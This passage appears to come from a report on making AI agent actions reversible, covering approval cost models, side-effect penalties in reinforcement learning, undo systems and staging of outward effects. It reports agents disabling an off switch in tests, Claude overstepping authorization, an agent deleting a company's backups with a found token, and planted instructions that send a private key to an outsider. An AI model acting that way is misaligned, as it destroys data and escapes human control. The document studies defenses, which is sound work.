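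The refund result also depends on leaving out the cost of reviewing refunds afterwards. At €60 an hour, thirty seconds of an approver's time costs €0.50, which accounts for all of *w*. If someone instead spends thirty seconds reviewing every refund afterwards, acting first costs €1.10, the same as waiting for approval. Once review is counted, acting first is better only if the company reviews faster, checks only some refunds, or puts a value on the customer getting the money sooner.

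The formula also assumes that no later review catches mistakes in actions that were held and then approved. If a later review catches mistakes in approved refunds as often as in unapproved ones, holding costs €0.50 + 0.3 × €0.60 = €0.68, again before counting reviewers' time. Acting first is still cheaper, but only by eight cents. The formula leaves out the cost of refusing a legitimate refund, which favors acting first, and any reluctance to risk a large loss, which usually favors holding.

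### Which inputs are hardest to know

With these inputs, acting first on the refund is €0.50 cheaper than asking first at any error rate *p*, because an error costs an average of €60 either way. Asking first becomes cheaper if the company catches fewer than about 51% of mistaken refunds in time, if reversal recovers less than about 59% of the loss, or if approvers miss fewer than 5% of errors.

The catch rate *q* is the hardest of these to measure, because the company sees only the errors it catches. If reviewers correct eight refunds in a month, the AI could have made ten wrong refunds or forty. Complaints don't help much, since few customers report a refund that was too generous. Staff could plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find, or have a second person recheck a sample from scratch. Estimates of *q* and *s* would soon be out of date, because *q* falls when reviewers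 are overloaded and *s* falls as time passes.

Planted errors can also measure *m*. If the invented company's approvers missed 86.4% of errors, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, holding an email for approval would cost €43.70, only slightly less than sending it unapproved. At the classifier's miss rate of 11%, the cost would fall to €6.00, even if the classifier were as slow and expensive as a person. Both rates are for shell commands, and a misdirected file may be harder or easier to spot.

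For the email, *L* is uncertain because a disclosure might cost nothing or lead to a lawsuit. Its exact value hardly matters, though, since holding is cheaper whenever the average loss exceeds about €714. At a loss of €50,000, the agent should send emails without approval only if fewer than about one in 70,000 discloses a file.

The company can't establish a rate that low from its own experience. After 1,000 emails without a disclosure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 70,000, the company would need about 210,000 emails in a row without a disclosure, which would take more than 14 years at 40 a day. It would also have to notice every disclosure, and the agent's model would have to stay the same throughout.

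Averages can mislead for refunds too, because an agent that misreads a policy repeats the mistake, and a reviewer who misreads it the same way will approve the mistake every time. A company that catches 80% of its errors over a year could still have weeks in which it catches none.

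## Training agents to prefer actions that can be undone

In the earlier sections, the company decides which of the agent's actions to hold. Another approach is to train the agent to avoid actions it can't undo, so that fewer of them reach an approver or a reviewer. Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2021 and tested them in simulations and simple games.

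An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed discouraging agents from having large effects on their surroundings, and noted that this would first require defining a baseline for measuring change, which turned out to be a large part of the difficulty.

### Learning the way back

A robot that practices a task usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (learned rules for choosing actions) together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the robot and its surroundings to their starting state.

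The reset policy also helps prevent actions that can't be undone. Before each forward step, the software looks up *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward the reset policy is expected to earn if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. When it falls below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

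In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm learning to push a puck needed half as many manual resets as under standard training and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as under standard training and earned more reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

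The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. That is tolerable in a simulation, but the invented company can't let its agent learn about bank details by sending refunds to strangers. Eysenbach and colleagues also treated all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counted the same as pushing a block out of reach. A real robot also has to work out from noisy sensors whether it has returned to the start. A customer-service agent has a similar problem, because a restored record looks the same whether or not the customer saw the wrong version.

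*When to Ask for Help* (2022) improved the timing of human intervention. Its agent learns to recognize states it probably can't leave and asks for help when it reaches one, instead of repeatedly trying to get out.

### Counting lost options

A reset policy is only concerned with getting back to the start. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead counted how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach. They subtract a penalty from the task reward *r*:

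total reward = *r* − β*d*

Here β sets how much the penalty matters, and *d* is the relative reachability measure:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0), summed over all states *s* in *S*.

*S* is the set of all states, *c* is the current state, and *b* is the baseline state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*x*; *y*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. In the simplest version, with no chance involved, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states in *S*, comparing *c* with *b*, and gains don't offset losses.

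Suppose a customer record at the invented company can be active, suspended, anonymized or deleted. The agent can switch freely between active and suspended, and can anonymize or delete the record from either state. An anonymized record can only be deleted, and a deleted one can't be restored. The record starts out active and stays active if the agent does nothing.

| Agent's action | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty, *d* | Simpler penalty: can the agent get back? |
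|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymize | Anonymized, deleted | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Delete | Deleted | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |

With β at 10, the penalty for deleting the record is 7.5. The agent therefore avoids deletion when it is only a shortcut that earns 2, but goes ahead when the customer has asked for it and the task earns 20. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this flexibility because some tasks need irreversible steps, and their example was breaking eggs for an omelette.

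Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with an older measure they call unreachability, which reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't return to the baseline. The agent therefore gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The researchers tested both measures in a grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner. Pushing it right is safer, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Unreachability gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one and wedged the box. With relative reachability, it took the safer route.

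A second version of the measure discounts states that take longer to reach. With a discount of 1% per step, the penalty for suspending the record would be 0.0025, because returning it to active takes one step. Discounting therefore slightly penalizes even reversible changes, which causes problems with some baselines.

### What "doing nothing" means

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer return to the starting state. An agent penalized for losing that ability therefore took the dish off the belt, although this did not help with its task. Without any penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone.

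They next compared the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would fall and break if the agent did nothing, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Under the discounted penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The undiscounted version of relative reachability avoided this "offsetting" because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

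Turner and colleagues, whose method is described below, proposed a more general remedy called the stepwise baseline. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed the vase test. However, the software must project both possibilities forward, because a vase placed on a belt may not break until several steps later.

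The stepwise baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering, so the agent receives no added penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Another drawback for a company that relies on undo is that the penalty gives the agent no reason to restore a phone number it has replaced with a wrong one, because the wrong number becomes part of the next baseline. The earlier baseline can give the agent a reason to restore the old number, but it also encourages the agent to reverse good changes, so someone still has to specify which changes were mistakes.

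### Keeping other goals within reach

Calculating relative reachability exactly quickly becomes impractical because it involves comparing every pair of states. Twenty of the customer records above can be in 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and the number of pairs is the square of that. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact calculation wasn't feasible beyond simple grid worlds and suggested using a representative set of states instead.

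Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals *i*.

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent would expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward becomes *r* − λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

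For example, suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals, and that after some action it could earn 2, 6 and 7. The absolute changes add up to 8 + 0 + 3 = 11. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.55, and with λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for the action is about 0.37.

The agent is also penalized for making the third goal easier, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to shut down. Krakovna and colleagues later confirmed in a similar test that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, at least when losses were measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. They added that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes.

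Turner and colleagues could generate the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough in one test. They think this works because breaking things makes many goals harder at once, including the one the designers meant to specify. In five small grid worlds, the full method avoided every side effect they tested for, while relative reachability with its original baseline passed three tests and an ordinary agent passed two. The difference comes mostly from the choice of baseline and the decision to penalize gains, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. The full method also had a perfect model of each world, and a version that had to learn without one failed the off-switch test.

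Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns and can easily destroy green ones that the reward ignores. This time a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, was enough to help. Side effects fell to 28% and 39% of those produced by the same learning algorithm without a penalty on two tasks, but only to 63% and about 75% on two others. Reward was 11% higher on one task and lower on another.

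Those results are encouraging but uneven, and the agents were tested in the same environments they were trained in. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on any changed cell caused even fewer side effects on two of the tasks, but they usually earned no reward on the task with randomly growing patterns. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent became so cautious that it stopped moving.

### Learning from the order of events

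Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility by training a classifier to predict which of two events in an agent's experience came first. The method doesn't require listing states or choosing other goals, and it needs no human labels because the recordings already contain the order. A vase is always whole before it is broken, so the classifier learns to predict that order with near certainty. A door can be open before or after it is closed, so the classifier can do little better than chance. Near certainty therefore suggests that something irreversible happened between the two events.

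One method uses this estimate to discourage an agent from taking irreversible steps while it explores, and the other blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested both on balancing a pole on a moving cart, crossing a lawn without ruining the grass, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. In the simpler tasks, agents learned to avoid failures and side effects entirely, even without access to the reward. A threshold is harder to use in Sokoban, because solving a level may require a push that can't be undone.

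The order of events is only indirect evidence of whether someone could reverse them. If staff at the invented company never have a reason to restore an old address, every record will show the same order, and a simple edit will look irreversible. The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent that repeatedly posts and deletes a public notice will produce records in both orders, so posting will look reversible even though people have read the notice.

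*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes two further features of the method. The classifier compares events only within a fixed window of time, so it can miss returns that take longer, and it applies a single threshold to every kind of action. The paper proposes instead to keep a running estimate of how often the agent actually returns to a state within a chosen number of steps, and to add an explicit rollback. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a recent benchmark for learning without manual resets.

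### From grid worlds to language models

Work on language-model agents has mostly applied these ideas through checks outside the agent. Kang and colleagues cite learned reset values and event order as forerunners of their reversibility score, and Waghmare and Sufi cite reset policies and relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals in the attainable-utility penalty with scores from several overseers. This let weaker models restrain a deliberately misaligned coding agent.

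Developers can also put the caution they want into words. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. A written principle doesn't require a list of states, and it can cover things that grid worlds leave out, such as whether a customer has read an email. But the model has to recognize that an action is irreversible and judge whether the user has authorized it. Models can misjudge authorization, as in Anthropic's 52 real cases of Claude overstepping.

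Even when training succeeds, a large enough reward can outweigh the agent's preference for reversible actions. In the deletion example, the agent deletes the record whenever the task's reward exceeds 7.5, whether or not the customer asked for the deletion. The invented company would therefore still need to hold its emails for approval.

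## Building undo for the agent's own systems

An agent that edits records before anyone checks them is only safe if the company can put the old records back. Inside its own systems, the company can build that ability in three ways:

- Restoring a saved copy, or snapshot. The company copies a customer's file before the agent rewrites it and puts the copy back if the rewrite was wrong. Nobody has to know what the agent changed, but everything else in the file goes back too.
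- Applying an inverse operation from a log. If the agent changes a phone number, the log keeps the old one and staff write it back, leaving the rest of the record alone. This works only for operations that have an exact inverse.
- Running a compensating action, such as charging the customer again after a mistaken refund. Both payments stay on the customer's statement.

### Sagas

Compensation is often the only option on a system the company doesn't control. Its standard form is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. Sagas are useful when a single all-or-nothing transaction is impractical because a task runs for a long time or involves several independent services.

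A saga splits the task into smaller transactions that each take effect immediately. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write these as T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pair each Tᵢ with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent booking a trip:

| Step | Action | Result | What the traveler holds |
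|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight | Succeeds | Flight |
| T₂ | Book the hotel | Succeeds | Flight and hotel |
| T₃ | Book the car | Fails | Flight and hotel |
| C₂ | Cancel the hotel | Succeeds | Flight |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight | Succeeds | Nothing, apart from any cancellation fees |

The system undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It also needs details from the original calls, such as the airline's confirmation number to cancel a flight.

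A saga can't recover more than the suppliers allow. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. If it had booked the hotel first and checked the total before buying the flight, it could have cancelled the hotel and not bought the flight.

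### Testing undo on files, databases and browsers

Waghmare and Sufi used four small text files to compare three methods of undoing an agent's edit after someone else has changed the file. The first restores the whole file from a saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change.

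| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Brings back the old file | Brings back the old file | Brings back the old file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

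Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had done some. The invented company would have the same problem if it relied on a nightly backup. Restoring the whole customer database to fix one wrong edit could erase the agent's other 239 edits that day and all the changes staff had made.

An undo can return a database exactly to its original state and still lose data. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The undo restored the original state by dropping the table, which also deleted the new row.

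A conditional reverse update worked better for changed values. It writes the old value back only if the row still holds what the agent wrote. It restored the agent's row when someone had since edited a different row, and did nothing when someone had edited the agent's row.

A soft reset is a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, the version-control system. It worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

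In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Text that the page had saved locally after every change came back in all three. The browsers ran under different settings, which may explain the differences between them.

These cases were chosen to probe particular weak points, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. The edits also came one after another, whereas a real colleague might save a change during a rollback.

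### Agents with undo built in

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combined snapshots with undo for outside databases. Their software runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and running programs it can save between tool calls. It can't take a snapshot of a database that someone else runs, so it turns each change into three statements that take effect together:

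1. Save the rows that the change will affect.
2. Make the change.
3. Record which rows it changed or added.

To undo the agent's actions, the software writes the saved rows back into the database, deletes any rows the agent added, and restores the sandbox. It blocks any database call that it can't undo this way.

Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system-administration, software and database tasks, partly because it can save the sandbox while the agent waits for the language model's next response. Guo and colleagues measured the added time by replaying recorded runs. Their prototype handles remote changes only in SQL databases.

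They also assume that only the agent changes the part of the database it uses. At the invented company, staff and customers edit the same records as the agent, so writing back the saved rows could erase their work, just as restoring a whole file did.

Perera and colleagues built a saga for agents that choose their steps as they go. Their software, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem seems temporary, then looks for another tool that can do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order and reports to the agent what it has undone. A developer or a tool's publisher can specify which tool cancels which. If neither does, a language model has to work it out.

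Chang and Geng's SagaLLM plans the task in advance. It records which steps depend on which, so it can work out which ones to compensate for after a failure. Chang and Geng argue that language models can't reliably check their own work, so separate agents check the results.

Perera and colleagues compared the two systems on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, running each task three times. They also tested an ordinary agent, with and without instructions on how to recover.

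| System | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC did best with the weaker model, but with the stronger one, recovery instructions alone did as well as RAC. No system using GPT-5.4 completed the task closest to the trip example, in which the agent had to cancel two flight bookings after a third failed. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. Perera and colleagues also couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and had to modify it, so the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM.

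An automatic undo can also run out of control. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on one task, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up.

More worryingly, if RAC can't find a compensating action, it defaults to treating the tool as having had no effect that needs undoing. Perera and colleagues chose this default because stopping at every tool without an undo would block harmless actions such as printing text to a screen. But an email tool may have no undo either, and RAC would let the agent send the email and then leave it out of the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unclassified tools as irreversible is safer here.

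RAC mostly reacts to calls that fail. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses repairs that run successfully but leave a cloud service worse than before. Its agents must be able to reverse such repairs, a property called transactional no-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, likens this property to a rollback mechanism. It also notes that evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

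The STRATUS approach depends on detecting when things have got worse. Error rates and response times can show this in a cloud service, but most of the invented agent's mistaken edits would produce no such signal.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

All these methods depend on knowing what the agent did. Trofimov and Novikov consider an agent that tries to pay an invoice and gets no reply before the request times out. The payment may have gone through, or it may not have. Each obvious next step is wrong in one of the two cases:

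| Next step | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The company pays twice | The company pays once |
| Carry on | The company has paid once | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Request a refund | The refund cancels the payment | The refund is for a payment that never happened |

Waiting avoids the choice but leaves the task unfinished. Databases in a shared transaction have a procedure for settling such doubts later, but an outside payment service may not offer the agent one.

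One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent's software attaches to the payment and reuses on every retry. A server that recognizes the key returns the original result instead of paying again. Another is a status query, which checks whether the payment went through. The query can arrive before the original request does, so retrying with the same key is usually safer. A refund tool can also check for the original payment and do nothing if there wasn't one.

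*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when an action succeeds on the server but the confirmation is lost. It paired each faulty run with a fault-free one to separate agents that recovered badly from agents that couldn't do the task at all. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the fault-free runs. On the tasks they had shown they could do, they recovered correctly from the fault only 47% of the time.

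With simple retries, the agents duplicated the action in 53% of runs. Adding idempotency keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used servers that recognized the keys. On two of those three, duplicates fell to zero, from 60% for a subscription renewal and 35% for a wire transfer. On five tasks where nothing on the server blocked duplicates, the agents repeated the action in every run, with or without a key.

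A more capable agent might check before retrying, but only if the server offers a way to do so. The company can also add protection to its own systems. One of the test databases would not apply the same change twice, which prevented duplicates even without a key. The invented company's refund system could likewise reject a second refund for the same returned item.

### Restoring the agent's memory

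Suppose the agent pays a refund, and someone then restores its memory to a point before the payment. The agent no longer has any record of paying and may pay again.

An idempotency key may not prevent this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model writes the request afresh, so a key computed from the wording may not match the original. For example, "damaged item" might become "item arrived damaged". The company can avoid this by basing the key on the order number and the returned item, and storing it outside the agent's memory.

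*Always-On Agents* warns that restoring an agent can also bring back permissions that someone has since revoked. The survey recommends recording irreversible outside effects, so that a restored agent receives the recorded result instead of repeating the call. Planarian leaves the agent's history in place when it rolls back the environment, and adds a note about what happened. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's earlier context but keeps a separate memory of previous attempts.

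Restoring the agent's own state is also often not enough to fix a failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that going back to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

The first error typically came about 18% of the way through a run, and its effects usually became visible much later. By then, the most recent snapshot would often have contained the error, so a company needs to keep older ones too. Claude did the annotation, so these figures depend on how well it traced each failure to its source.

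### Rules for a dependable undo

The company should save the old state before the agent acts, and confirm that the copy exists. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software didn't make the edit whenever it couldn't save a copy. For record edits, the company can save the old value and make the change in a single database transaction, as Planarian does, so that neither happens without the other.

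The invented company should also practice restoring its records. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and notes that rollback may require the earlier tool versions and settings as well as the data. The company could have the agent make 20 deliberate mistakes in a test copy of its records, let staff edit some of the same records, and then run the undo. Staff would check that the mistakes were gone and that their own edits had survived. The exercise would also show how long an undo takes and whether it can finish within the undo window.

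To avoid overwriting later changes, the undo should by default revert a value only if it is still the one the agent wrote. Otherwise, a person should decide which version to keep.

Backups need protection from the agent. The PocketOS agent used a token it found to delete the company's backups along with its database, so a written instruction to leave backups alone would have been weak protection. The invented company could give its agent a tool that restores old values. The agent would have no credentials that let it delete or alter the saved copies, shorten how long the system keeps them, or change anyone's access. The record of past payments and their idempotency keys needs the same protection, because an agent that erases it could pay the same refund twice.

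## Holding outward effects until the task is checked

Backups and inverse operations can restore the company's own data, but they can't recall a sent email. The company can stage such effects, which means preparing them completely but not releasing them until someone or something has checked them. Gray's design did this for real actions within a single transaction. Newer systems do it for an agent's whole task, so the agent works at full speed while everything that would leave the system waits.

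### One check for the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. Its running example is an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, which works like a password for software. It then summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can leak the key.

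Cordon handles the task like this:

1. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a file again, but nobody else does.
2. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content and whether the agent has authority to send it.
3. Cordon records which result came from which source. Here the log leads to the summary, and the summary leads to the Slack message.
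4. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the record of sources together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to a destination without authority to receive it.
5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Cordon tracks where content came from, so it treats the message as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would miss an encoded copy. The drawback is that Cordon may treat a harmless summary of the same log the same way. A person can approve such a message, but the approval covers only that message and destination, for a limited time.

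The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) checks its work more often. It works in cycles of exploring, running code and validating the result, and only validated updates reach the next cycle. This stops an early mistake from shaping later work. But a leak like the one in the Slack example can develop over several cycles, so a system that sends messages would still need a check of the whole task.

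### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the violating effect went through in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

In one case, an agent ran a cleanup command that would have deleted many files in a folder it was allowed to change. A sandbox would not have blocked the command, because it stayed within that folder. Cordon staged the deletions as a batch and discarded them because there were more than its policy allowed.

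The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapted defenses, and used Cordon's own rules to define violations. An email that gives a customer the wrong advice might not break any of those rules. On ordinary tasks from a subset of τ-bench, the agent did about as well with Cordon (90.0% completed) as without it (87.5%). That comparison measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often Cordon would delay a legitimate message.

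The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the reviewer approved everything. When the reviewer refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, because a refusal ended the task early.

Cordon discarded staged work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials on local files, excluding the preparation that makes a fast rollback possible. It took a median of 179 milliseconds to get from the failed step to the check that work could resume, compared with 100 for an ordinary Git restore. But the Git restore left a median of 73 differences behind and failed all 15 checks, while Cordon left none and passed them all.

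### Letting the agent continue while an effect waits

An agent that calls a tool expects a result, so the software has to return one even while it holds back the real effect. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles actions differently depending on what the agent needs back. The software applies file changes to a copy that only the agent sees. If a request would return only a report of success, as when the agent sends a message, the software holds the request and returns a stand-in result. If the agent needs the actual answer, as when it fetches a web page, the software has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

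Waiting can also produce evidence about whether an action is harmful. In one example, an agent sets up a code repository by following an outside guide, which includes a step to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a set of changes. Such scripts are common, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. KAIROS holds the new script in the staged copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent next saves its changes, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider. KAIROS blocks the request and discards the script.

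On AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants hostile instructions, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% when unprotected. A stricter version, which blocked every action that couldn't be approved under its written policy, stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding doubtful actions for a later decision instead of blocking them therefore roughly doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security.

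By default, a language model makes those later decisions, and hostile text can mislead it too. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting the model decide only the cases that the policy leaves open.

A stand-in result can also mislead the agent. If the invented company's agent receives the result "sent" for an email, it may record in the customer's file that the customer knows about a refund, and a reviewer may then refuse the email. The stand-in should show that the email is waiting for review, and the company should stage the email and any edits that depend on it together.

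### Keeping abandoned plans from having effects

Some agents try several plans at once and keep the best one. If every plan can send email, a customer may receive a message from each. In *TomasuLLM* (2026), each plan runs in a private copy, and the software blocks network sends that it can't defer.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the emails and treats each plan as a separate transaction. When the agent's controller chooses a plan, Atomix waits for earlier work on the same records to finish and checks that nothing the plan relied on has changed. It then releases that plan's emails and discards those from the other plans.

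Atomix holds only some outward effects. In a travel example, it books the flight, hotel and car immediately and holds only the confirmation email. If the controller drops the plan, Atomix cancels the bookings, as a saga would, but the hotel still sees a booking that soon disappears. Cordon would hold bookings like these in its outbox, but then the agent wouldn't have a real booking to plan around.

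In a controlled test with two to 16 plans at a time, Atomix let no effects through from abandoned plans. Three comparison methods, set up to protect only database rows, let every abandoned plan send its email. With 16 plans, this produced 3,000 unwanted emails in 200 trials. In another test, one of those methods was set up to cover email, and it too leaked nothing. The choice of method may therefore matter less than whether it covers every channel through which a plan can have outside effects.

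In that other test, Atomix stopped all 500 unwanted emails and released all 500 valid ones. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent. Atomix also doesn't evaluate content. In a further test, it let through all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a separate check, which stopped all 22.

### Everyday forms of staging

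Staging is common outside AI, although the person who releases the effect and the result of a timeout vary. These are typical arrangements, and individual contracts and products differ:

| Form | Who releases it | On what evidence | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | The sender | The text and the recipient | It stays unsent |
| Pull request, a proposed code change | Someone with authority over the code | The changed lines and test results | It stays open and may conflict with later changes |
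| Database branch, a separate copy for trying changes | The database's owner | Tests on the copy | The live database stays as it was |
| Dry run, a report of what a command would do | Whoever runs the real command | The predicted changes | Nothing happens, and the prediction goes out of date |
| Price quote | The buyer | The price and terms | The offer lapses |
| Hold on a room or seat | The customer | The rest of the trip works | The seller offers it to others |
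| Card payment authorized first and captured later | The merchant | The goods are ready or the final amount is known | The authorization expires and the customer's money becomes available again |
| Escrow with a third party | The escrow agent | Proof that the agreed conditions are met | The contract decides, often through a refund or a dispute process |

Some of these already affect other people. A hold keeps a room from other guests, and a card authorization reduces what the customer can spend. They are still easier to undo than a completed purchase, provided the agent knows when they expire and what cancelling them costs.

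Database researchers also use "escrow" to mean reserving part of a shared quantity, such as items in stock, without a third party. In Patrick O'Neil's escrow method of 1986, each transaction reserves the amount it may need, and other transactions can use the rest without waiting. If ten items are in stock and unfinished orders have reserved four and three, another order can take up to three. The database makes the deduction final when an order commits. If the order fails or the system cancels it after a timeout, the items return to stock. A shared refund budget could work the same way, which would stop several agents from each spending the last €500.

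Quotes and dry runs let an agent learn something before it commits. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a negotiation has no equivalent, because the agent can't learn how the other side will react until it sends an offer. The company can check the offer in advance and limit its terms, but it can't see the outcome of the whole negotiation before anything is sent.

### Releasing several effects together

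A task may end with several outward effects, such as a refund through a payment company and an email through a mail provider. The software has to release them one at a time, so the second may fail after the first has gone through. Atomix then retries a limited number of times, stops, and reports which effects went out.

Mohammadi and colleagues agree with Trofimov and Novikov that software sitting above the tools can't remove this limit. Databases get around it by waiting until every participant has guaranteed that it can finish, then telling them all to do so. Ordinary email servers and many web services don't offer such a guarantee.

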